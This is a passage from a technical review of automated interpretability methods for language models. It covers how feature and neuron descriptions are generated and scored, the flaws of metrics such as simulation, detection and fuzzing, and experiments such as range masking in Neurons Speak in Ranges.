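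The model first learns from Neuronpedia's descriptions. It then writes several candidate descriptions for each of a new set of features, and a second model writes texts to match each candidate. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its texts. He et al. pair the best candidate with one that scores clearly lower, choosing the highest-scoring such candidate where possible. These near misses work like hard negatives, but they are descriptions rather than inputs. Training makes the model more likely to write the better description in each pair and less likely to write the other. A second round repeats the process with candidates from the improved model.

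One feature's description began as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature strongly. After the first round of refinement, the description mentioned shipbuilding, ship classes and the ships' fates, and 80% of the texts activated the feature strongly. After the second, it specified the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and all the texts did. Another feature's description began as HTML tags in general. Narrowing it to the tag for a table footnote did not improve the success rate, but changing it to the tags for superscript raised the rate to 100%.

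In all six layers that the researchers tested, across three models, texts written from the trained model's descriptions strongly activated the feature more often than those from any competing method. The lead over the best competitor was between 2.7 and 9.3 percentage points, and the competitors included descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a good result for a method that describes features without using any activating examples.

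The training score still favours the extreme end of the activation range. For the A and B neuron, "A together with B" would score 1.2, while "A" would score 0.8 and "B" only 0.2. Training would therefore favour the combination, even though it accounts for only 50 of the neuron's 50,950 activations per million tokens. A published description of a feature for the programming language Dart may show a similar effect. It lists several of Dart's libraries and technical terms, and a test sentence containing most of them reached an activation of 136, while the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded was 81. A description like this helps in writing text that strongly activates the feature, but it may be a poor guide to the text that normally activates it.

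### Counterexamples to "reasoning" features

Testing can also show that a description names the wrong concept. Several groups have looked for features that represent reasoning by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions and ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions often contain words such as "wait", "first" and "therefore", so a feature for those words would pass the comparison too. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) set out to determine whether such features represent reasoning or only these words.

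They first give a mathematical reason to expect the problem. Suppose that a model's activations on reasoning text have two parts. One is a cue of strength a, always in the same direction, such as the word "wait". The other has overall strength b and varies from text to text across n directions, because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. Suppose also that the dictionary contains all of these directions. A sparsity penalty of weight λ then shrinks every value by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2. On average, the varying part keeps at most this fraction of its squared size:

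√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

For example, if a and b are both 1, λ is 0.5 and n is 100, the cue keeps 75% of its strength. The varying part is typically about 0.1 in each direction, well below the cut-off of 0.25, and keeps at most 1.4% of its squared size. The SAE would therefore have a feature for "wait" and almost nothing for the rest. This simplified model of an SAE captures little of how training proceeds, but the experiments don't depend on it.

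For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into 64-token web passages. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the combination. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the selected features' average activation rose from 417 to 550, about the same as on real reasoning text (558).

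The upper figure of 90% includes small effects, and the researchers classified each feature by the most effective of several ways of inserting words. Even so, inserting just three words into a passage that involves no reasoning had a large effect on between 23% and 66% of features in their 14 main combinations.

Features that did not respond to inserted words went through a refinement loop designed to refute the label "reasoning". In each round, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what the feature detects, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that contained the proposed pattern but no reasoning, which counted if it activated the feature to at least half of its maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning text that had strongly activated the feature, which counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The loop ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early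 once it had three successful counterexamples of each kind.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on passages in which the writer plans an answer, with phrases such as "I needed to" and "Initially, I need to examine". It also fired on directions for tourists who first need to cross a jungle path and then a bridge. When Gemini rewrote the planning passages without that sentence pattern, the feature did not fire. Gemini therefore described it as detecting a grammatical construction, in which a purpose comes first and words such as "first", "then" and "must" follow. The label "reasoning" was too broad because it covered planning passages without this construction, and too narrow because it left out the tourist directions, so a slight change would not have fixed it.

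None of the 248 features that went through this loop met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. This is strong evidence against labelling a feature "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning text, but weaker evidence that no genuine reasoning feature exists. The researchers note that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could respond to both a verbal cue and some aspect of reasoning.

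The standard is also demanding, because Gemini can make up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and only three need to succeed. Many useful features might fail it. Running the same loop on features with an undisputed meaning, such as the one for Arabic script, would show how many pass.

### An agent that did not beat one pass

Parkhamchuk and Payne expected testing to improve descriptions, but it did not raise the descriptions' scores. Their study comes from the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a research programme. They began with Delphi, open-source software that produces descriptions in one pass, and manually checked its descriptions of the first 50 features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. A good description had to cover most of the activations, be one or two sentences long, allow for edge cases and weaker activations, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

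Nineteen of the 50 descriptions (38%) failed. Seven fitted the activating text poorly, mostly because they were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input when the feature was about predicting the next word. Two were wrong, including one that gave "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". Three were too hard to read, including one that took 89 words to express what the researchers put in 14. More than half of the failures therefore concerned readability or effects on output. With a sample of 50, the true failure rate could be from about a quarter to a half.

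They then built an agent to correct these faults, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model. It could look at examples from the whole activation range, not just the strongest ones. It could also write texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, matched pairs that differ in one element, and texts designed to break its current description. In one case, sentences about music videos showed that a feature responds to recorded evidence and not to the word "video" in general. In another, Delphi had described a feature as responding to the word "on", and the agent correctly traced it to nouns related to television.

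Finally, they asked human interpretability experts to describe the same features. The experts could test their own prompts and change each feature's activation. Haiku then scored all the descriptions for 27 features. In the detection test, it judged which passages activate the feature, and in the fuzzing test, it judged whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate it. A third score used embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning.

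| Descriptions by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Delphi, one pass | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' descriptions were the best of the three by the five criteria, but that the scorer, Haiku, handled them badly. The experts had noticed that a feature's strongest examples often look clean, while the weaker activations, more than 98% of the total, look different and much noisier. They added qualifications to cover the weaker activations, and Haiku had trouble applying those qualifications.

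In one example of this problem, Delphi described a feature as "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The experts said it fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Their description includes everything in Delphi's but scored only 59%. If the additions were wrong, they would lower accuracy somewhat on passages with "thus far" or "to date", but such passages are unlikely to be common enough to explain a drop of 38 points. It is more likely that Haiku misapplied the longer description. The embedding scores, where the experts came within two points of the other methods, also support this explanation.

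For another feature, the experts' description mentioned grammatical words used in unusual ways. This description scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance, although it had predicted activations accurately when the researchers tested it by hand.

Parkhamchuk and Payne take the three sets of scores as weak evidence that the features themselves limit how well descriptions can score. On this view, no short description of a feature that mixes concepts can score well, whoever writes it. In support, they compared features by the share of total activation that falls on the most common token. For features where that share was at least half, the best descriptions scored 91.6% on average. Where it was below a tenth, they averaged 76.7%. The agent's scores also correlated with Delphi's across features, at 0.81.

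This shows that some features are harder than others for both methods, but each of those two groups contained only five features. It also doesn't distinguish a feature with no good description from one whose description Haiku cannot apply. The experts' low scores reflect the scorer more than the features, since a feature can have a short description that scores well and a careful one that fails, as in the "so far" example.

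In the same study, a simple script that tried several ways of writing a description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi, so higher scores than theirs were possible. Parkhamchuk and Payne regard the script's result as exploiting the scoring method rather than as better interpretation, which is probably right.

The agent forgot earlier findings during long investigations, held on to bad hypotheses, and sometimes replaced a correct description with a worse one. For the feature with the unusual grammatical words, it tested four theories over five rounds, then made 45 attempts at rewording its answer and gained about two points. As the researchers adjusted its instructions, its descriptions came to resemble Delphi's, because those scored well. The gain in *Multi-shot AutoInterp* suggests that a stronger model might use the same tools much better.

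With 27 features, the gap of 2.2 points between the agent and Delphi is too small to show that either is better, but the agent is clearly more expensive. At $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, describing a million features with it would cost between $390,000 and $1.7 million. EleutherAI, the organisation behind Delphi, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features in one pass would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent's cost would be hard to justify for a whole dictionary, though reasonable for a few features that matter to a safety audit. Asking people, or a much stronger model than Haiku, to apply the same three sets of descriptions would show how much of the gap between the experts' score and the others came from the scorer.

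## How descriptions are scored

The human experts' descriptions in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study may have scored badly only because the scoring model misapplied them. A better scoring model would fix this, but scores would still depend on which inputs the test includes and how it counts errors. Two reasonable tests can therefore rank the same descriptions in opposite orders, especially if a feature's weak activations mean something different from its strong ones.

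### Four common tests

The oldest of the common tests for language models is simulation, which comes from OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2. A language model reads the description and predicts the feature's activation on every token of some text. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the true activation on token i, pᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation. Large activations influence the score most because they are furthest from the average.

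Atkinson and Feucht explain that the OpenAI team used correlation as a substitute for measuring effects on the model's behaviour, which takes more resources, and checked that people also preferred the high-scoring descriptions. Feldhus and Kopf object that a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the description. Because a model might also favour descriptions in its own style, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses two models from different companies to test each other's descriptions.

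Detection scores a description only on how well it predicts which passages activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues introduced this test because they treat a description as a classifier. They argue that knowing when a feature is active accounts for most of the variation in its activation, since dictionary features are inactive on nearly all text.

Fuzzing is the task of judging whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Detection and fuzzing can expose different errors. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it identifies the right token in every activating passage, so it could score well on fuzzing. Detection would expose the error if the test included passages such as "the bus stop".

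Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features using Llama 70B would cost about $600 to $700 with detection or fuzzing, and between $3,600 and $18,700 with simulation. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted passages of text, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with their ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

A fourth approach is to generate new inputs from the description and see whether they activate the feature. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, do this for image networks. An image generator produces pictures from the description, and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on them with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. One of their scores is the AUC, which PRISM's benchmark also uses: how often a generated input activates the neuron more than a control does. The other is the mean activation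 difference (MAD):

MAD = (average on generated pictures − average on controls) / standard deviation on controls

They checked both scores on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. In ResNet-18, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98, while random labels averaged 0.47.

### One feature under different tests

Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens. Its activation is 1.0 on 10 tokens that express concept A and 0.1 on the other 90, which express an unrelated concept B. Suppose also that the scoring model applies every description perfectly, so any difference in scores comes from the test.

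Precision is the share of tokens fitting the description that also activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating tokens that fit the description. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the table, a description that gives no activation strengths predicts an activation of 1 for tokens that fit it and 0 for all others.

| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation |
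|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 100% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| "B" | 100% | 90% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| "A or B" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| "A strongly, B at a tenth of the strength" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The description "A" has an excellent correlation score, although it misses 90% of the tokens on which the feature fires. "A or B" covers all of them but has a much lower correlation, because it predicts the same activation for both concepts. "B" scores far higher than "A" on F1 but far lower on correlation. Only the description that states how strongly the feature fires on each concept scores well on both measures.

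The example also shows a limit of Paulo and colleagues' argument for treating descriptions as classifiers. Their argument works for features whose nonzero activations are similar in size. This feature's nonzero activations differ tenfold, so knowing exactly when it fires accounts for only 33% of the variation in its activation (0.57²).

Detection scores for "A" depend on how the researcher picks the activating examples. Suppose half the test examples activate the feature and half don't. If the activating examples are the 10 strongest, "A" is right every time. If they are drawn equally from each activation band that contains any, half show A and half show B, and "A" is right 75% of the time. If they are a random sample of all activations, "A" is right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. "A or B" would be right every time in all three tests, so a test that used only the strongest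 examples and non-activating inputs would give both descriptions the same score.

Testing on generated inputs doesn't reveal the missing concept either. With each token as a separate input and random tokens as controls, the AUC is 0.999 for "A" and 0.99 for "B". The MAD is about 30 for "A" and 3 for "B". Both scores depend on inputs that fit the description, so they miss the problem with "A", which occurs on inputs that don't fit it.

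The F1 ranking can also reverse, depending on the threshold above which the feature counts as active. If only activations above 0.5 count, "A" has a perfect F1 of 1, and the score for "A or B" falls to 0.18. Choosing a metric or a threshold therefore requires judging whether weak activations matter.

### Whether weak activations should count

The dispute over the "Golden Gate Bridge" label also affects the choice of metric. Correlation gives most weight to strong activations, so it suits Templeton and colleagues' interest in influence on the model's output. In the example, A accounts for 92% of the sum of squared activations. Including weak examples can also make a description worse, as it did for Paulo and colleagues' food feature.

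F1 counts every firing equally, and 90% of the firings here come from B. This makes it suit their critic's concern with what an observer can infer when a feature fires. Weak activations can also have a large combined effect, as Oikarinen and Weng found when they removed neurons from an image network.

*Beyond Top Activations* had crowdworkers label whether a concept was present in 90 images per neuron, drawn from across the activation range, and compared the labels with the activations. Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums ranked first. The study suggests this is because they fit the whole range, while other methods' descriptions were too specific to cover lower activations. But testing across the range assumes that lower activations should count, so the result doesn't show that they should. A study restricted to the top images might have ranked the methods differently.

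The choice depends on how the description will be used. An alarm that responds to every firing needs a description that covers weak activations, but an alarm that ignores activations below 0.5 could safely use the label "A". Much of the disagreement disappears if the description states the activation range it covers and the test uses the same range.

### Confident descriptions with high error rates

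In OpenAI's study, the team said that a score of at least 0.8 meant the description accounted for "most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". A high score was easy to misread as support for a stronger claim, that the neuron activates on all text that fits the description and on nothing else. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested this stronger claim in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

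The researchers randomly sampled 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence, to test whether the neuron fired on them. The researchers checked these sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fitted the description.

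Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired for Wednesday in one sentence but not for Thursday in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, described as responding to colour words, fired for violet and pink but not magenta.

Recall is low partly because any activation above zero counts, including weak activations that barely affected OpenAI's score. The low recall therefore doesn't contradict the claim about top-activating behaviour. The low precision is a more serious problem, because more than a third of the text fitting a description did not activate the neuron at all.

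Huang and colleagues show how simulation scoring can miss a description that is too broad. OpenAI's test used ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Random passages rarely reveal this kind of error, as with the feature for locks in computer code. If a neuron fires only on "2000", the description "the years 2000 and 2001" will almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about "2001".

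Among the 300 descriptions, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so a score of 0.95 is no reason to trust a description more than a score of 0.82. Simulation scores may still be useful in general, because all 300 descriptions had scored between 0.8 and 1, and even a good measure can fail to rank descriptions within such a narrow range.

### Testing the metrics

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* compares 18 metrics by damaging correct descriptions. It represents a description as a list of labels, one per input, that record whether the concept is present.

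The missing-labels test deletes half of the positive labels at random, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which makes the description too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases. Each metric's score had to drop by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. The table shows the share of real neurons for which each metric's score dropped by at least that much.

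| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Correlation on top and random examples | 88% | 60% | No |
| AUC, as CoSy uses it | 53% | 100% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | No |

Intersection over union and cosine similarity also passed, as did the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all activation thresholds.

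When metrics fail, it is mostly because concepts are rare. Suppose a concept occurs on 10 of 10,000 tokens, and a description covers those 10 but wrongly includes 10 others. Accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9%, because the description is right about the other 9,990 tokens. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, because it ignores tokens that neither fit the description nor activate the feature.

Adding top-activating examples to a test makes the correlation behave more like recall, which never penalises a description for being too broad. This explains how descriptions with high simulation scores could do so badly in Huang and colleagues' study. Tests on generated inputs instead favour descriptions that are too narrow, because they have no labels for inputs that activate the feature but don't fit the description.

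The researchers treat a description that gives only one of a polysemantic feature's concepts as too narrow. The missing-labels test does not reproduce this error, because it deletes labels at random, which removes strong and weak activations alike. For the feature that responds to A and B, deleting half the labels from "A or B" at random lowers the correlation from 0.57 to about 0.40, so correlation passes the test. Deleting all the labels for B, which is the error in a description written from top examples, raises the correlation to 0.96. A version of the test that deleted only the labels for weak activations would show which metrics can detect this error.

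In a second comparison, the researchers measured how reliably each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, using neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored highest, at 0.88, followed by F1 at 0.81. Correlation scored 0.66 when calculated only on top-activating and random examples. These results support correlation as a general metric, but neurons trained to detect one class provide little evidence about how well it works for features that change meaning.

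### Bad descriptions and bad features

A low score can mean that the description is wrong or that the feature has no good description. *FADE* tries to separate these cases with four scores. Three concern what activates the feature, and the fourth, faithfulness, concerns the model's output.

- **Clarity.** A language model writes texts from the description, and the score measures how reliably they activate the feature more than random natural texts do. It equals |2 × AUC − 1|, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
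- **Responsiveness.** A language model rates natural texts, from both the strongest and lower activations, for whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present. The score compares activations on the texts with and without the concept, in the same way as clarity, and leaves out the partial cases.
- **Purity.** The same ratings show whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept. Purity averages the share of texts that contain the concept over different activation thresholds.

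One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "years of experience under one's belt", but its description was just "belt". The description scored low on clarity because texts about belts rarely activated the feature. It scored high on responsiveness and purity because strongly activating texts did mention belts. The feature has a clear meaning, so the description needs correcting. Another feature's description captured its main concept but scored low on purity because unrelated text also activated the feature strongly. The paper calls this feature clearly polysemantic.

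Low purity can result from a description that is too narrow, so it does not prove that a feature is polysemantic. A feature for pets described as "dogs" would have low purity because cats would activate it just as strongly. Someone has to look at the remaining examples to decide whether they share a broader concept with the described ones.

FADE's scores can also miss meanings that appear only at weak activations. For the A and B feature, the description "A" would score almost perfectly on all three measures, because every A token has a higher activation than every B token. If A and B tokens all had an activation of 1.0, purity would fall to about 0.1. FADE also leaves out texts rated as partly expressing the concept, which could hide a gradual broadening of meaning, such as from the Golden Gate Bridge to other landmarks.

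The measures reveal problems that simulation scores miss. Among the 10% of Llama 3.1 8B neuron descriptions with the highest simulation scores, clarity and responsiveness were only slightly better than in the full sample, and purity was worse.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test features without using descriptions. They give 15 short excerpts that activate a dictionary feature to GPT-4.1-mini, which writes ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new excerpts that activate it. For example, a feature whose examples all mention watermelons should activate on new sentences about watermelons. If it doesn't, the description "watermelons" will fit the examples but predict activations that don't happen.

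They sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and kept the 2,061 that had enough examples and still fired on shortened excerpts. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new excerpts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. The true share of such features could be higher, because the filter probably favoured simpler ones.

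People compared the generated excerpts with a feature's real examples, without knowing which were which, to check whether poor excerpts explained the failures. They rated 79% of the generated excerpts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from the features. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider, across seven types of SAE. This fits with feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific feature covers.

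Sensitivity could help to interpret a low clarity score. If texts written from a feature's examples activate it but texts written from its description don't, the problem is probably the description. If neither set of texts activates it, the problem is probably the feature itself. In preliminary runs, Tian and colleagues found that adding an automatically written description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general. But sensitivity doesn't measure whether a feature combines several concepts, so a feature that fired reliably for both watermelons and tax law would get a perfect score.

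### Unstable scores and structural clues

Even a suitable metric may give different results when someone repeats the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured this by drawing new activating examples, changing the source of the text, switching the explainer or rewording the description. For each change, it calculated the share of variation in scores that came from consistent differences between features. A share below 0.5 counts as poor reliability.

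When new activating examples were drawn for Pythia-160M, a small model, the share was 0.35 for fuzzing, 0.18 for detection and effectively zero for simulation. Rewording the description had much less effect on simulation and detection, where the share was above 0.8, but for fuzzing the share was only 0.24. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but the ten best features by simulation or detection in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance.

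Some of this instability may come from mixed features, because a new draw can favour a different concept. Some may come from the sample size, since 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens contain few activations of a rare feature. Either way, a score from one small draw is a poor basis for choosing a feature to study or monitor. Comparing types of SAE is also risky, because these choices together affected scores more than the type of SAE did.

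A score can also be stable for the wrong reason. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that simple rules could answer many test questions without using the description or even the text. The clearest example is Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2. In excerpts that activate the feature, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum activation. In excerpts that don't activate it, the software bases the number of marks on how many tokens are active in the activating excerpts, including those below 30%. The non-activating excerpts therefore had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for the activating ones.

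A rule that only counts the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on these tests, where 0.5 is chance. The language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838. The rule had an advantage because Chen told it how many marks the silent excerpts carried. A second rule, which had to infer this from the marks alone, still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The evidence from 27 tests for Gemma was too limited to show that the second rule did better than the language models.

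Because of how Neuronpedia cuts its excerpts, a token's position also helps predict its activation. The stored GPT-2 excerpts are 17 tokens long, and 91% of the activating ones have their strongest activation on the middle token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gives a correlation of 0.73 with the true activations, whatever the feature responds to.

A scoring model may not use a clue even when one is present. When Chen rearranged the marks so that their number and position no longer revealed the answer, a Llama model's accuracy changed by only 0.001, so it had apparently not relied on either. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, but those excerpts may have been harder to judge. Chen concludes that the level of these scores is weak evidence about a description, but does not claim that published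 rankings are wrong.

A scoring model trained on such data is even more likely to ignore the description. One small model that Chen trained without any descriptions reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them. Swapping in another feature's description can show whether a scorer uses what it reads. On excerpts cut at random positions, one commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the activations when it read the right description, and 0.01 when it read another feature's. Even with a scorer that passes this control, high scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, since partly random dictionaries also score well on description tests.

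### Scoring a feature without describing it

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, propose evaluating features without descriptions. They regard a feature as interpretable if people can recognise what activates it, even if nobody can put it into words. In their main test, intruder detection, a person or language model gets five short passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

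In a test on SAEs for SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters, people found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on individual features correlated with theirs at 0.84, so a language model can replace people reasonably well in this test. A version that uses less computation, by comparing numerical representations of the passages, correlated with the human results at only 0.48.

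All four activating passages come from the same tenth of the activation distribution, so researchers can test weak activations separately. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% even for the weakest activations. This is evidence that weak activations are not just noise, at least for those features.

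By itself, though, this test cannot detect a change of meaning between activation ranges. For the A and B feature, the strongest tenth contains only A and every other tenth only B, so someone could find the intruder every time without noticing that the feature has two meanings.

A second version of the test checks whether a feature's meaning changes with activation strength. All five passages activate the feature, but four come from one tenth of the activation distribution and the fifth comes from another. If the feature meant the same thing at every strength, the fifth passage would be hard to identify. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the odd one 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features cannot both have a single meaning and be simply on or off.

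When the intruder was strong and the other four were weak, however, accuracy fell to about 13%, below chance. If the features switched cleanly from one concept to another, the intruder would be equally easy to spot whether it was the strong passage or the weak one. More likely, the weak passages vary a good deal and the strong one is a clear example of what they loosely share, so the model picks a weak passage as the odd one out. These features therefore seem to have broad or noisy weak activations more often than a distinct second meaning. This result averages one model's performance over many features, so it doesn't rule out distinct second meanings in some of them.

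Leaving out descriptions avoids the explainer's errors, but it also removes the information most users want. An auditor cannot learn from an accuracy of 80% whether a feature responds to deception or to stage magic, or whether an existing label is right, and users get no label to search for. If the passages in the second test differ, someone still has to read them to find out whether the feature has a broader meaning at low strength, a separate one or none.

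## Changing a feature's activation and watching the output

The common scoring tests measure how well a description predicts when a feature activates, but not how the feature then affects the model's output, and the two can differ. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, but makes the model more likely to write about war. A good description needs both concepts, because the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

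A dictionary feature can respond to one concept in the input and promote a different one in the output, because its encoder weights and decoder direction need not concern the same concept. Language models also predict the next word, so recognising one concept is often useful for predicting another.

Researchers measure a feature's effect by intervening on it. They ablate it by setting its activation to zero, or steer by raising its activation or adding a chosen direction to the layer's activations. Ablating a dictionary feature subtracts its decoder direction multiplied by its activation. A feature that fires strongly for concept A and weakly for an unrelated concept B therefore adds the same direction to the layer in both cases, but with a smaller magnitude for B. Later layers may still respond differently because the rest of the text differs.

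### Zeroing part of a neuron's range

If a neuron's activation ranges belong to different concepts, removing one range should harm only one concept. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, test this with a method called NeuronLens. Clustered compositional explanations divide up the activation values first and then look for concepts, but NeuronLens starts from labelled classes, such as the four topics in the AG-News collection. For each class, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activations and assigns the class this range:

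[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

If the activations follow a bell curve, the range contains about 99% of them. The researchers then set the neuron's activation to zero whenever it falls inside the range and leave it unchanged otherwise.

In Llama 3.2 3B, they did this for the 30% of neurons in the next-to-last layer with the largest average activations on the target class, ignoring sign. The table compares this with zeroing the same neurons completely. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and it was 7.0 for the unmodified model.

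| Dataset | What is zeroed | Fall in accuracy, target class | Fall in accuracy, other classes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 4 topics | Whole neurons | 0.934 | 0.660 | 12.8 |
| AG-News, 4 topics | Range only | 0.935 | 0.484 | 8.0 |
| Emotions, 6 classes | Whole neurons | 0.795 | 0.696 | 11.6 |
| Emotions, 6 classes | Range only | 0.797 | 0.594 | 8.1 |
| DBPedia, 14 classes | Whole neurons | 0.992 | 0.912 | 12.2 |
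| DBPedia, 14 classes | Range only | 0.986 | 0.663 | 7.9 |

Range masking and whole-neuron masking are almost guaranteed to lower accuracy on the target class by similar amounts, because the range covers nearly all of that class's activations. Accuracy on the other classes is therefore more informative. On AG-News, it started at 100%, since the researchers kept only articles that Llama had classified correctly, and fell to about 52% with range masking and 34% with whole-neuron masking. Even with range masking, then, Llama got nearly half of the untargeted articles wrong. In GPT-2, which the researchers had trained on each task, range masking affected the other classes much less. On DBPedia, it lowered their accuracy by only 0.015, compared with 0.154 for whole-neuron masking.

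### How much the ranges overlap

Haider and colleagues argue that each class's activations form a bell curve and that the curves overlap little. They provide good evidence for the bell shape, but two identical bell curves would pass the same tests. Separation depends on how far apart the means are compared with the spread. If two classes have the same standard deviation and their means are d standard deviations apart, the share of one class that falls inside the other's range is

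Φ(2.5 − d) − Φ(−2.5 − d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Distance between means, in standard deviations | Share of the other class inside the range |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.6% |

The means therefore have to be more than 2.5 standard deviations apart before the range excludes even half of the other class.

The paper's measurements show that many classes are closer than this. For Llama on AG-News, 56% of the pairwise overlaps were greater than half, and only 18% were less than a quarter. On the emotions dataset, 76% were greater than half. Two equal bell curves that share half their area have means about 1.35 standard deviations apart, which would put 87% of one class inside the other's range. This is only a rough guide, because the paper calculates overlap from the AUC. The claim of little overlap holds best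 for a version of BERT trained on DBPedia, where 86% of overlaps were less than a quarter. Among the neurons that the paper plots, those with the largest activations also had less overlap than the rest, so the neurons that the researchers zeroed may have less overlap than neurons overall.

Range masking could also do less damage just because it changes fewer activations. Zeroing the same number of activations at random, or in a range of equal width elsewhere, would show how much of the benefit depends on choosing the right range. This comparison matters most for perplexity, since range masking leaves activations outside the range unchanged.

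Varying the width of the ranges gives better evidence that they are specific to a class. In GPT-2 on AG-News, widening the range from 0.3 to 2.4 standard deviations on each side reduced accuracy on the target class from 90% to 61%, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 94.5% to 93.1%. Widening it further, to 4.5, barely changed accuracy on the target class but reduced accuracy on the others to 88%. But some of this specificity comes from the choice of neurons. In GPT-2's last layer, zeroing whole neurons chosen for one emotion reduced accuracy on that emotion by 0.53 and did not change accuracy on the others.

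The method also worked well on narrower concepts. When the researchers targeted Llama's predictions of the word "has", range masking reduced accuracy by 0.45 on "has" and by 0.04 on other verb forms. Masking whole neurons reduced it by 0.33 and 0.36, respectively. Results for pronouns, brackets and punctuation were similar, though each test used only 100 examples.

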